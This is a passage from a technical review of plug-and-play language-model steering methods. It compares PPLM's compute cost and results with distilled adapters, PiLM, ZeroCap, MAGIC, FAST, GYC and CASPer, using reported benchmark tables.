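| Total | 8 | 42 |

A discriminator doubles the backward work as well as the forward work, because the gradient runs back through the soft token's pass and then through the steered pass that produced the token. The totals assume that a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass. That is roughly right for PPLM, which needs gradients only for the activations. Training also needs gradients for the weights, which about doubles the compute for a backward pass.

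The first row understates the arithmetic, because that pass covers the whole text. At the hundredth token, the script reprocesses a hundred positions. A graphics processor (GPU) handles these positions in parallel, so the delay grows more slowly than the arithmetic. A program could avoid the repetition by keeping a second, unsteered cache.

Dathathri and colleagues suggest that updating only a window of recent positions can save computation. The script doesn't save any, because it computes the gradient for the entire cache and then multiplies it by the window's mask. It also stores the perturbation in the computer's main memory and moves it to and from the GPU at every update. With 24 layers and ten updates, that means 240 transfers in each direction for every token. PPLM requires neither the full gradient nor these transfers, so a better implementation could run faster with the same number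 of updates.

Computing gradients also takes memory, because the backward pass uses intermediate results that ordinary generation discards. The perturbation and its gradient must be stored too, and each is as large as the cache. For the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, a 100-token cache takes only about 20 megabytes at four bytes per number, but this grows with the length of the text and the size of the model.

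Reranking multiplies the computation by the number of drafts. Ten drafts of 50 tokens with a discriminator take about 21,000 passes, compared with 50 for a single unsteered draft. The script generates the drafts one after another. Processing them together would change the result, because the script would compute one gradient length per layer across all the drafts, and a large gradient in one draft would shorten the steps in the others.

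### Why the timings differ by a factor of a hundred

Three studies timed PPLM, each on a different model. Madotto and colleagues ran it on the chatbot DialoGPT, and Yang and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 Medium. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, ran it as a baseline on a smaller model they had trained with the GPT-2 architecture.

| | DialoGPT Medium | GPT-2 Medium | Small GPT-2 architecture |
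|---|---|---|---|
| Reported time with PPLM | 148.5 seconds per token | 60.55 seconds per 50 tokens | 80 minutes per 50 samples |
| Seconds per token | 148.5 | 1.2 | 1.5, if samples have 64 tokens |
| Updates per token | 75, or 25 for positive replies | 10, if the published sentiment settings apply | 30 |
| Reported time for comparison | 0.123 seconds per token with an adapter | 1.39 seconds per 50 tokens without steering | 80 seconds per 50 samples with Diffusion-LM |

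On GPT-2 Medium, PPLM took 44 times as long as plain GPT-2, close to the 42 times predicted by counting passes for ten updates with a discriminator. Each pass took about 0.03 seconds with or without PPLM. The smaller model's timing also fits. Thirty updates need about 122 passes, so 1.5 seconds per token is about 0.012 seconds per pass, and this model has half as many layers as GPT-2 Medium.

The DialoGPT timing is the outlier, and much of the gap comes from the number of updates. In *Supplementary Material*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) list 75 updates per token for five of their six attributes, 7.5 times the number in PPLM's published sentiment settings. These updates require about 302 passes, which would take 9 seconds at 0.03 seconds each, still far below the reported 148.5 seconds. However, Madotto and colleagues generated ten candidate replies and kept the best. If the reported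 time covers all ten, generated one after another, the estimate rises to about 90 seconds. The older graphics card and the dialogue history in front of each reply could account for the rest.

The speed-up from adapters, about 1,200 times, is therefore relative to an unusually slow version of PPLM. At its published settings, PPLM takes roughly 8 times as long as plain generation with a word list and 40 times as long with a discriminator, before any reranking.

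### Eighty minutes for one success in ten

Li and colleagues also measured how well the slow baseline worked. They trained their models on 50,000 restaurant reviews and asked for a particular detail, such as Japanese food or a five-star rating. A sample counted as a success only if it contained the exact value requested. They tested 200 targets, with 50 samples for each.

PPLM succeeded 9.9% of the time. FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method of reweighting tokens with a classifier that looks ahead, reached 69.9%. Diffusion-LM, the model introduced in the study, reached 81.2%. PPLM's text was also the least fluent of the three, as measured by a separate language model.

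Li and colleagues suggest that PPLM suits broad attributes and may not help with a target as narrow as naming one restaurant. Its classifier averages the hidden states over the passage, and a single name or rating may have little effect on that average. They left PPLM out of their four other tests, which required a certain length or grammatical structure, because an average contains no usable information about position. Tuning may also have contributed to the failure, since they tried 10 and 30 updates per token but fixed the step size at 0.04 and the KL weight at 0.01.

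Diffusion-LM also follows a classifier's gradient, but it works on all the words at once instead of from left to right. It starts with a random vector for every word position and gradually turns these into word vectors over 200 stages, with three gradient steps at each. Unlike in PPLM, later stages can still correct a mistake early in the sentence. Diffusion-LM takes 600 gradient steps whatever the length of the text, while PPLM needs 1,920 for 64 tokens at 30 updates each.

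Li and colleagues report that Diffusion-LM was 60 times faster than PPLM, but they processed Diffusion-LM's 50 samples in one batch and PPLM's one at a time. Without batching, Diffusion-LM would have taken at most 80 seconds per sample, or 67 minutes in total. Batching could therefore explain most of the speedup. The two methods' numbers of gradient steps differ by much less than a factor of 60.

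### Adapters trained on PPLM's replies

Slow generation is a bigger problem for a chatbot, whose user waits for each reply, than for a story that can be generated overnight. At 148.5 seconds per token, a 20-token reply takes about 50 minutes, compared with two and a half seconds using Madotto and colleagues' adapters.

An adapter is a small network inserted after each layer of the frozen language model. It takes the layer's hidden state x and adds a correction:

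f(x) = ReLU(LN(x) · W_E) · W_D

Adapter(x) = x + f(x)

LN, or layer normalization, rescales the vector to a standard range. The matrix W_E then compresses its 1,024 numbers to 100, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and W_D expands the result back to 1,024. If f(x) is zero, the hidden state passes through unchanged.

The two matrices contain 204,800 numbers per layer, or about 4.9 million over 24 layers. Madotto and colleagues give the adapter's total as 5.175 million parameters, which is about 1.5% of DialoGPT's 345 million but about a thousand times the size of PPLM's five-class sentiment discriminator. Each attribute has its own adapter.

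To make the training data, Madotto and colleagues took short contexts from 100 open-ended conversations and had PPLM write a reply to each one with the desired attribute. They trained the adapter on about 80% of the contexts and kept the rest for testing. The training loss was

L = −Σₖ Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, Dₖ)

where Dₖ is the k-th dialogue context and s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens of PPLM's reply to it. The loss is low when the model with the adapter gives PPLM's reply a high probability. Only the adapter's weights change. Madotto (2021), in *Taming the Beast*, describes this as distillation, the usual term for training one system (the student) on the output of another (the teacher).

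Once trained, the adapter needs no classifier or backward pass. Its fixed weights apply the same function to every hidden state, whereas PPLM calculates a shift for the text at hand.

### A higher score with fewer words

The adapters outperformed the method that generated their training data. Madotto and colleagues scored each reply with classifiers that were not used for steering.

| | Plain DialoGPT | Weighted decoding | PPLM | Adapter |
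|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute score, separate classifiers (%) | 32.9 | 34.5 | 49.5 | 70.0 |
| Attribute score, steering discriminator (%) | 46.5 | 50.2 | 73.3 | 96.5 |
| Perplexity | 39.6 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 41.6 |
| Distinct words (Dist-1) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The adapter scored higher than PPLM on every attribute with a separate classifier. The score rose from 59.2% to 83.1% on sport and from 47.3% to 68.7% on business, but hardly changed on science and technology, where plain DialoGPT already scored 91.0%. For negative replies, the main paper reports 51.7% for PPLM, but according to the supplement, that figure came from a different, rule-based tool. PPLM scored 39.8% with the classifier used for the other methods, so the adapter's 73.1% was a larger improvement than the main table suggests.

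The overall averages also don't match the individual results. The five attributes with separate scores average 62.9% for PPLM and 83.4% for the adapters, compared with overall averages of 49.5% and 70.0%. A seventh attribute that the paper leaves out might explain the difference. The paper's 4,200 human judgements fit seven attributes, not six, and Madotto and colleagues mention on their code page that they also generated replies with a toxicity classifier. The adapters lead by about 20 points on either average.

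Human readers agreed with the ranking. They compared two replies to the same context and chose the one that showed the attribute better, or answered "both" or "neither". They preferred the adapter to PPLM in 38.6% of comparisons and PPLM to the adapter in 5.7%. When asked which reply sounded more human, they chose each method 9.5% of the time and answered "both" 77.1% of the time. The adapters therefore gave stronger control without sounding noticeably less human, at least in single replies.

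The adapters' replies became more alike. Negative ones used words such as "horrible" and "terrible", and positive ones used "amazing" and "excited". One adapter's negative description of its day ended with "So, so, so, so horrible." When the attribute was hard to fit into the context, the adapter sometimes added it at the end of the reply. For example, when the other speaker asked how it was, the business adapter generated a polite answer followed by a question about the speaker's favourite brand of hair conditioner.

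Some of the improvement in perplexity may come from this narrow vocabulary, so the human ratings are better evidence that the text stayed fluent.

### How the student could beat its teacher

Selection probably explains a large part of the higher score, since a network that imitates PPLM perfectly should score the same as PPLM. According to their code page, Madotto and colleagues have PPLM write ten replies to each context and then train the adapters on its output. If they kept only the best of each ten for training, as they did in the evaluation, each adapter learned from replies that had already been selected. At test time it wrote ten candidates of its own, and the discriminator picked the best.

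A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. By the discriminator's own judgement, PPLM succeeded 73.3% of the time with ten attempts. If all attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a single attempt succeeds with probability q, where

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.733

This gives q = 0.12. The same calculation gives q = 0.29 for the adapter's 96.5%, so a single adapter reply would need to succeed only 29% of the time, even though 73% of the replies it learned from were successes. An adapter could imitate its selected training data quite poorly and still beat PPLM.

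The assumptions are too simple, since some contexts are harder to steer than others and candidates for the same context tend to resemble each other. Comparing single replies from each method would measure the effect of selection directly. Madotto and colleagues reranked ten candidates for every system, so their results can't separate the adapter's performance from the effect of the second round of selection.

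Training can also filter out errors. If PPLM's updates are too strong in one reply and produce an odd phrase, that phrase is unlikely to recur in hundreds of others, so the adapter is unlikely to learn it. Words that recur often, like "awesome", become more likely. This would explain why the adapter had both better perplexity and a smaller vocabulary. Training also used a KL weight of 0.5, compared with 0.01 in PPLM's updates, which may have kept the adapter closer to DialoGPT's normal writing.

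The adapter may also benefit from training on complete replies, whereas PPLM looks only one token ahead. The adapter's loss includes the opening words of replies that turned out well, so it can learn openings that tend to lead to the attribute.

The test may have favoured the adapters slightly. Each context is a two-turn window that slides along a conversation, so neighbouring contexts share a turn. Madotto and colleagues split the contexts at random, so many test contexts would overlap with training contexts. The adapters would therefore have seen parts of their test conversations during training. PPLM couldn't benefit from this overlap because it doesn't learn from earlier replies.

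### Steering with rewards from sampled text

Yang and colleagues designed their Plug-in Language Model (PiLM) to use existing classifiers that read ordinary text, which PPLM can't do. Like PPLM, PiLM updates the cache, but it obtains the gradient differently.

PiLM samples N continuations from the current text, each n tokens long, and asks the outside classifier for a reward R for each one. It then estimates the direction in which the cache should move:

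∇R̄ ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ R(τᵢ) ∇ log p(τᵢ)

H ← H + α ∇R̄

Here τᵢ is the i-th continuation and p(τᵢ) is its probability under the language model. The update makes continuations with high rewards more likely. The gradient passes only through the language model's probabilities, so R can come from any program that returns a number.

This is REINFORCE, the noisy estimator that Dathathri and colleagues rejected. Yang and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over 100 continuations of ten tokens each. To limit computation, they update the cache once every ten tokens instead of before each one. For sentiment they apply the update twice each time, so a 50-token passage needs 10 updates, compared with 500 for PPLM at its published settings. The reinforcement-learning version, PiLM-RL, has to sample 10,000 tokens to write 50, but it took 21.39 seconds, about a third of PPLM's time.

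Sampling works less well for rare attributes. If only one continuation in a thousand earns any reward, all 100 samples will earn none about 90% of the time, and the estimated gradient will be zero. A classifier that gives partial credit avoids this problem because the samples still get different scores.

The reward for sentiment combines a classifier's probability with a penalty for perplexity:

R = p(sentiment | text) − 0.05 · perplexity

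Reducing perplexity from 24 to 14 adds 0.5 to the score, as much as raising the classifier's probability from 0.5 to 1. So the fluency term has a large influence here, unlike the KL penalty in PPLM's word-list updates.

For topics, the reward uses vectors that represent word meanings to measure how close each word of the continuation is to the nearest word on the list, then adds up the two highest values. Related words that aren't on the list therefore also count. Steering stops once two topic words have appeared in the text, so repeating a word like "experiment" isn't continually rewarded, as it is in PPLM.

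### Predicting the update

The second version, PiLM-Controller, dispenses with the sampling as well. While PiLM-RL runs, each update provides a pair consisting of the original cache h and the updated cache h̃. Yang and colleagues trained a network with two fully connected layers, the Controller, to predict the second from the first:

θ = argmin (h̃ − Controller(h))²

During generation, the Controller replaces the cache at the same intervals as before, but without computing rewards or gradients. Generating 50 tokens took 2.2 seconds with the Controller, compared with 1.39 seconds for plain GPT-2 and 60.55 seconds for PPLM.

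When similar caches received different updates, the Controller minimizes squared error by predicting the average update. If two updates moved a number by 0.8 and 0.4, it should predict 0.6, which removes some of the sampling noise. But updates of 0.6 and −0.6 average to zero, so the steering disappears. Regression therefore suits attributes that need roughly the same shift in every text.

Yang and colleagues tested sentiment control on the openings from the original PPLM study, using a separate classifier to evaluate 45 passages for each sentiment.

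| | Positive success | Negative success | Perplexity | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 11.1 | 0.75 |
| PPLM | 0.79 | 0.58 | 14.5 | 0.65 |
| PiLM-RL | 0.99 | 0.97 | 13.9 | 0.79 |
| PiLM-Controller | 0.93 | 0.98 | 13.7 | 0.77 |

PiLM is much stronger than PPLM on these figures, particularly for negative text, where PPLM barely improved on plain GPT-2. But human readers comparing PPLM with PiLM-RL preferred PiLM-RL 34% of the time and PPLM 33%, and called the rest ties. They preferred PiLM-Controller to PPLM by 42% to 32%. Average fluency ratings were 3.33 for PPLM, 3.43 for PiLM-RL and 3.35 for PiLM-Controller.

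One explanation is that training improved PiLM's scores from sentiment classifiers more than its ratings from readers. It was trained against one classifier and scored by another, and both may respond to the same superficial cues. But the readers may also have been poor judges. They rated text from PREADD, a prompt-based method, 3.14 for fluency, only slightly below PPLM's, even though its perplexity was 2,271 and it almost never passed the grammar check. Readers who gave such text that rating could easily have missed a real difference in sentiment. The near-tie is a reason to doubt the size of PiLM's advantage, but it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

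### Topic words on and off the list

The topic test used PPLM's seven topics and 20 openings. Yang and colleagues counted the distinct topic words in each passage, from the list used for steering and from a second list that no method had used.

| | Listed words | Held-out words | Passages with a listed word | Passages with a held-out word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 31.7% | 29.5% |
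| PPLM | 2.58 | 0.69 | 89.1% | 49.5% |
| PiLM-RL | 2.63 | 0.97 | 92.9% | 60.0% |
| PiLM-Controller | 2.06 | 0.97 | 76.9% | 63.3% |

PiLM-RL used about as many listed words as PPLM and clearly more held-out ones, probably because its reward favors related words. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether sampled gradients are better than PPLM's. Giving PPLM a score based on word similarity would be a fairer test.

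The Controller kept PiLM-RL's gain in held-out words but lost some of its precision. Nearly a quarter of its passages contained no listed word, compared with about a tenth for PPLM. This is consistent with averaging, which should preserve a general shift towards a subject better than a push towards one particular word. On prompts chosen to produce toxic text, the Controller and PPLM both lowered average toxicity from 0.28 to 0.22, while PiLM-RL lowered it to 0.19.

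### Lookahead and resetting the cache

Yang and colleagues attribute much of PiLM's fluency to longer continuations, which reveal more about where a text is heading than the next token does. They varied the length in a sentiment test:

| Tokens in each continuation | Success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 124.8 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 12.8 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 10.8 |
| 30 | 0.82 | 11.2 |

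With a single token of lookahead, every passage had the right sentiment but was close to unreadable. Five tokens restored most of the fluency with little loss of control. However, the lookahead length also sets how often PiLM updates the cache. A 50-token passage gets 50 rounds of updates at a length of 1 and two at a length of 30. Fewer updates would improve fluency and weaken control even if looking ahead had no benefit, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of updates explains the loss of control. Holding the number of updates constant would show how much lookahead contributes.

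A second test measured the effect of letting shifts build up in the cache. PiLM normally carries the shifts forward, as PPLM does, but an optional variant recomputes the cache from the plain text before each update. In the topic task, recomputing lowered the number of listed words from 2.69 to 1.96 and perplexity from 12.2 to 10.6. Plain GPT-2 produced 0.44 listed words, so the accumulated shifts account for about a third of the gain in control. They also reduce fluency somewhat, which supports the earlier suspicion that build-up contributes to PPLM's degeneration. The number of held-out words barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.67.

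### Where the Controller transfers and where it fails

A network trained on a few openings might memorise them. To check this, Yang and colleagues trained a sentiment Controller on one set of openings and tested it on another. It succeeded 87% of the time for positive text and 98% for negative, so what it learned applied to new openings, at least short, neutral ones.

The results were less consistent on LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta.

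| | Positive success | Negative success |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| With PiLM-RL | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| With PiLM-Controller | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat with a written instruction | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The same with PiLM-Controller | 0.96 | 0.99 |

For negative text, the Controller raised success by only 10 points, while PiLM-RL raised it by 45. The cache updates therefore worked on the larger model, but the Controller predicted them poorly. LLaMA2-7B stores about 262,000 numbers per token in its cache, more than five times as many as GPT-2 Medium, so a two-layer network has a harder regression problem. The updates for negative text may also have varied more between passages and partly cancelled in the average. Yang and colleagues don't test either explanation.

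The last two rows raise a more basic doubt about whether steering is needed here. The chat version of the model, which Meta trained to follow instructions, reached 97% and 95% when told which sentiment to express. The Controller raised the score for negative text by four points and lowered the score for positive text by one. Yang and colleagues argue that steering remains useful for goals that are hard to put into words, but sentiment is easy to put into words, and they tested no other goals on this model.

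### New attributes need new training

Adapters and Controllers are quick because they handle only the attributes they were trained for. With PPLM, a user can type a new word list and steer towards it immediately. An adapter must first be trained on replies generated by running PPLM on hundreds of contexts, and PiLM-Controller on updates collected from PiLM-RL. Both networks also work only with the language model they were trained on. A PPLM discriminator has the same limitation, but training it requires only labelled text, not steered generation.

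The user also loses some control over strength. With PPLM, the user can change the step size between requests or partway through a passage. An adapter's strength comes from its training data. A user could try scaling its correction f(x), but Madotto and colleagues don't evaluate this. PPLM can also add the scores of several attribute models, whereas each adapter or Controller in these studies served one attribute. Yang and colleagues leave combining several Controllers to future work.

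Distillation saves time only after enough use. Madotto and colleagues had roughly 800 training contexts per attribute and a maximum reply length of 30 tokens, so PPLM had to generate up to 24,000 tokens before training could begin. At 148.5 seconds per token, generating 24,000 tokens takes about 41 days on one graphics card. PPLM's published settings use far fewer updates and would shorten this considerably. A busy chatbot would soon produce more than 24,000 tokens in the same style, after which the adapter saves time. Someone who wants one passage on an unusual topic would get it sooner by running PPLM directly.

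## The same cache update with image and text-pair objectives

The cache update requires a score that can produce a gradient for the cached keys and values. This score can come from a word list or a small discriminator, or it can measure how well a text fits an image or another text. Researchers have adapted the update to caption photographs, steer a model that works from a source document, and write test sentences for other classifiers.

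### Captioning an image through the cache

*ZeroCap* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2021) captions images with the same frozen 345-million-parameter GPT-2 that PPLM used, although GPT-2 was trained only on text. It guides GPT-2 with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a text into another. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, measures how well the text fits the image.

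GPT-2 starts from the words "Image of a" and adds one token at a time. At each position, ZeroCap takes the 512 most probable next tokens, appends each one to the caption so far, and uses CLIP to compare the resulting sentences with the image. The similarities give a target distribution:

pₖ ∝ exp(cos(E_text(sₖ), E_image(I)) / 0.01)

Here sₖ is the caption ending in candidate k, I is the image, and the two E functions are CLIP's encoders. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences in similarity. If the caption ending in "eagle" has a similarity of 0.28 and the one ending in "man" has 0.25, the target probability of "eagle" is e³, or about 20, times that of "man". If these were the only two candidates, "eagle" would have a target probability of about 0.95.

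ZeroCap then shifts the cache to lower the sum of two losses:

L = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ + 0.2 · CE(q, q⁰)

The first term, the CLIP loss, falls as GPT-2's steered next-token distribution q gives more probability to the tokens that CLIP favours. The second is the cross-entropy between q and the unsteered distribution q⁰, and it serves the same purpose as PPLM's KL penalty. ZeroCap takes five gradient steps per token with a step size of 0.3 and PPLM's layer-by-layer normalisation.

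Unlike the word-list score, the CLIP loss has a definite target. Its slope with respect to a token's logit is qₖ − pₖ, so in the example the push towards "eagle" ends once its probability reaches 0.95.

In ZeroCap, CLIP scores real sentences, and those scores enter the loss as constants. Only GPT-2's probabilities depend on the cache, so the gradient doesn't pass through CLIP. ZeroCap therefore needs no soft token, and CLIP doesn't have to share GPT-2's vocabulary. In principle, the scorer doesn't have to be differentiable, but it must be fast enough to run on 512 sentences for every token.

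Tewel and colleagues also used beam search, keeping five partial captions at a time. GPT-2 splits "zebra" into "zeb" and "ra", and without beam search ZeroCap skipped the odd-looking "zeb" and described zebras as striped animals. To limit repetition, the researchers halved the probability of any token generated in the last four steps.

### Low scores and unusual abilities

Tewel and colleagues tested ZeroCap on COCO, a standard set of photographs with human-written captions. The three systems they compared it with had all been trained on COCO captions.

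| | ZeroCap | ClipCap | CLIP-VL | VinVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 14.6 | 108.4 | 134.2 | 140.9 |
| CLIP similarity to the image | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| CLIP similarity to human captions | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Different words used | 8,681 | 1,650 | 2,464 | 1,125 |

CIDEr measures how many words and phrases a caption shares with human-written captions, giving more weight to distinctive phrases. It favours systems that have learned the annotators' style, which explains part of ZeroCap's very low score. ZeroCap scores nearly as well as those systems when CLIP compares the captions by meaning. Its higher score for similarity to the image is weak evidence of quality, because ZeroCap also uses CLIP to select its words.

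Human raters preferred ZeroCap to ClipCap on 50 other images from the web. On a five-point scale, they gave ZeroCap's captions 3.98 for fitting the image and 3.79 for sounding human, compared with 3.21 and 3.17 for ClipCap's. But Tewel and colleagues picked images such as video-game screenshots and scenes that call for general knowledge, which suit a model trained on varied web text. On ordinary COCO photographs, ZeroCap often invented details, such as placing a motorcycle parked by a fence "in the southern province of al-Jazirah".

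ZeroCap also did things that the supervised captioners did not. It identified a tray of food as a flight meal and named celebrities, cities and cartoons. When the prompt was "Image of text that says", it read a sign as "The University of Stanford".

Because CLIP represents an image as a vector, a user can also add and subtract images before captioning the result. Subtracting the American flag from a picture of Barack Obama and adding the German flag produced "Angela Merkel". Tewel and colleagues built 320 such analogies of five types, and the right answer appeared in ZeroCap's first five words 28% to 33% of the time, depending on the type. ClipCap scored at most 5% on four types but 24% on matching leaders to countries, close to ZeroCap's 28%.

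### Choosing tokens without a gradient

ZeroCap already has a CLIP score for each candidate, so it could pick the best one and skip the gradient. Tewel and colleagues tried two versions of this.

| | CLIP similarity | Perplexity | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score alone | 0.98 | 8.61 | 8.9% |
| CLIP score plus language-model score | 0.91 | 6.04 | 20.6% |
| ZeroCap, with the gradient | 0.87 | 5.50 | 70.5% |

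The preferences come from 40 annotators and 50 images. For a cake shaped like a truck, ZeroCap wrote "Sean's truck cake", while the combined score produced a caption about a train car with a meaningless name. This comparison is the most direct evidence that the gradient helps, but the study reports only one version of the combined score, and balancing its parts differently might have worked better.

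Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Can See*, developed that alternative into a method called MAGIC. It gives each of the k most probable tokens v the score

score(v) = (1 − α) · p(v) − α · maxⱼ cos(h_v, hⱼ) + β · f(v)

and picks the highest. The first term is the language model's probability. The second penalises a candidate whose hidden state h_v closely resembles that of an earlier token, which discourages repetition. The third, f(v), is a softmax over the candidates' CLIP scores. On COCO, Su and colleagues used k = 45, α = 0.1 and β = 2, so an increase of 0.1 in f(v) counts as much as an increase of 0.22 in the token's probability.

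| | CIDEr on COCO | Speed relative to ZeroCap |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, no image | 3.8 | 69.9 |
| MAGIC with β = 0, no image | 7.7 | 50.4 |
| ZeroCap | 34.5 | 1 |
| MAGIC | 49.3 | 26.6 |

MAGIC's captions scored better than ZeroCap's, and it was almost 27 times as fast. Compared with sampling with no image, MAGIC took about 2.6 times as long and ZeroCap took 70 times as long.

These results don't isolate the effect of the gradient, however. Su and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on COCO's captions, without the images, which took less than two hours on one graphics card. They gave ZeroCap the same fine-tuned model, which is probably the main reason it scored 34.5 here and 14.6 in its own paper. About 20 of the 35 points between ZeroCap's original score and MAGIC's therefore came with the new language model, and the other 15 with the new way of choosing tokens. Those 15 points reflect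 several changes, since MAGIC also adds a repetition penalty and considers fewer candidates.

MAGIC's performance also depends heavily on the caption texts. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on captions from a different collection, Flickr30k, MAGIC's CIDEr on COCO fell from 49.3 to 18.3, not far above the 14.6 that ZeroCap reached with no caption training.

Researchers now often train a decoder on captions alone. In *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction*, Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025) trained one to write captions from CLIP-style text vectors and similar retrieved captions. At test time they gave it image vectors, and it reached a CIDEr of 108.3. Large multimodal models can also describe an image on request, but *One Patch to Caption Them All* (2025) classes them as supervised because they train on massive collections of image-text pairs.

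### Steering a model that reads a source text

BART has an encoder that reads a source text and a decoder that writes the output. Each decoder layer applies self-attention to the words written so far and cross-attention to the source. The keys and values for cross-attention come from the encoder.

Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) adapted PPLM to BART as a baseline in *FAST* and updated both the self-attention and cross-attention keys and values in the decoder. Updating the cross-attention set changes what the decoder draws from the source, such as which facts from an article appear in the headline. The cross-attention keys and values also exist before the decoder writes anything, so in principle PPLM can steer even the first word.

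Their attribute model was a classifier built on RoBERTa, a separate language model, rather than a layer on BART's hidden states. RoBERTa shares BART's vocabulary, so it can take the soft token as input. A full-sized classifier can then supply the gradient, but each backward pass has to run through both the classifier and BART.

Chai and colleagues tested three tasks: writing short or long news headlines, writing a sentence with a given purpose for a peer-review summary, and writing search advertisements with a given appeal, such as price. They had already trained BART to follow control codes for these attributes, so the baseline for PPLM was an already controllable model.

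| | Headlines | Review summaries | Advertisements | Advertisements per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART with control codes | 78.0% | 76.5% | 68.1% | 150 |
| The same with PPLM | 76.3% | 74.7% | 69.3% | 0.38 |
| GeDi+x | 82.7% | 83.7% | 77.9% | 8 |
| FAST | 82.5% | 87.1% | 80.5% | 150 |

The percentages show how often the output had the requested attribute. GeDi+x reweights each token by comparing BART's predictions under different control codes, without using gradients. FAST, which the paper introduces, uses BART to write a version of each training example for every other control code. It keeps the versions that a classifier confirms and retrains BART on the larger set.

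PPLM lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks. Chai and colleagues attribute this to greedy decoding, which they used with PPLM because beam search would have been too slow. On the review summaries, plain BART's accuracy was 76.5% with beam search and 70% with greedy decoding, and adding PPLM to greedy decoding raised it to 74.7%. Beam search therefore improved accuracy more than the gradient did, and took far less computation.

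Chai and colleagues also weakened the steering. After tuning, they chose a fusion weight of 0.3, far below PPLM's published settings, so the unsteered distribution had more influence than the steered one. The text still tended to repeat itself, so they had to add a repetition penalty. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with human-written text, fell from 32.6 to 29.5 on headlines.

### Rewriting a sentence to test a classifier

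A counterfactual test sentence is an edited copy of a real one that shows how a classifier responds to a particular change. If a sentiment classifier changes its label when "London" becomes "New Orleans", it is relying on the place name, which should not affect sentiment. Ordinary PPLM is poorly suited to writing such sentences because it continues a given opening, and its score does not reward keeping the rest of the original sentence.

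Madaan, Padhi and colleagues (2020), in *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, addressed this with a method called GYC, which first searches for a cache that makes GPT-2 reproduce the original sentence. It then shifts that cache further to change the attribute. The full objective, which GYC maximises, is

λₚ · proximity + λᵣ · condition + λ_H · entropy

The proximity term is the log-probability of the original sentence under the shifted cache. GYC starts with this term alone and reconstructs the sentence one token at a time, because optimising all the tokens together got stuck. It then lowers the proximity weight λₚ and adds the other two terms. The condition term rewards the new attribute. Its gradient can come directly from the classifier if the classifier accepts logits, or from REINFORCE if it only takes finished text. The entropy term keeps the samples varied.

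GYC turned "I am very disappointed with the service" into "I am very pleased to get a good service." On Yelp reviews, 70.3% of its sentences received a different sentiment label from the original, compared with 35.6% for PPLM with a word list. Their average similarity to the original was 0.61, compared with 0.31 for PPLM. The similarity scores are weak evidence for comparing the two methods, though, because PPLM received only the first two words of each sentence.

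On DBpedia, which has 14 categories, PPLM changed the label slightly more often (75.3% against 72.1%). A change to any of the other 13 categories counted as a success, so off-topic text could score well.

GYC's reconstruction is expensive for long sentences. Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, avoided it in their next method, CASPer, by using BART, which had already learned to reproduce its input. CASPer lowers the loss

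−log p(a|y) + Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ p̃ₜ)

where y is the new sentence, and pₜ and p̃ₜ are BART's unsteered and steered distributions at position t. (The paper prints a minus sign before the KL term, but its explanation calls for a plus.) Here the KL penalty protects the content as well as the fluency, because unsteered BART would copy the original sentence.

CASPer takes about 100 gradient steps per sentence. According to the paper's equations, it adds the perturbation to the decoder's last hidden state, not to the cached keys and values, so its objective is closer to PPLM's than its update is.

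CASPer's sentences resembled the originals more than PPLM's did, with similarity scores of 0.20 against 0.06 on Yelp and 0.23 against 0.05 on IMDB film reviews. Checklist, a tool that swaps single words, scored higher than both, at 0.32 and 0.30. The comparison doesn't include how often each method made the requested change, which is the main purpose of steering.

The three researchers also used CASPer to insert place names into reviews, kept each review's original sentiment label, and added the results to a sentiment classifier's training data. Accuracy rose from 89.9% to 92.0% on Yelp and from 90.1% to 91.2% on IMDB. They didn't try adding sentences generated by any other method, so the gain may not depend on gradient steering. Some edits also changed far more than the location. One turned a review of "a wonderful little production" into a review of a show about the wartime bombing of Libya.

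### When the gradient is worth its cost

Choosing among candidates works only if the language model already ranks a suitable word highly. A cache shift can also raise words outside the candidate list, and it carries over to later positions. This may explain why the gradient method did clearly better in ZeroCap's own test, where GPT-2 had never trained specifically on captions, but did worse than MAGIC once GPT-2 had learned how captions usually read. The explanation is tentative because the two tests used different scoring rules. If it is right, fine-tuning on plain text, which takes little compute, is worth trying before computing gradients at every token.

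As with adapters, the choice of method also depends on the number of outputs. FAST took 85 hours to train for the advertisements, 55 more than the BART model that PPLM steered. PPLM needed about 2.6 seconds per advertisement and FAST less than a hundredth of a second, so FAST takes less total time after roughly 75,000 advertisements. On these tasks, though, GeDi+x was faster and more accurate than PPLM and needed no more training.

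Using a gradient through the whole model is easiest to justify when the goal concerns a complete sentence and nobody has trained a model for the task. GYC had to preserve one part of a sentence while changing another, which is hard to judge one candidate token at a time. Even for this task, CASPer could drop the compute-intensive search for a starting cache once BART supplied the reconstruction.

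## Classifier gradients at a single layer, and fixed steering vectors

PPLM sends its gradients back through the whole language model, which makes it slow. In a cheaper design, the classifier reads the hidden state h of one layer, and the program changes that same hidden state:

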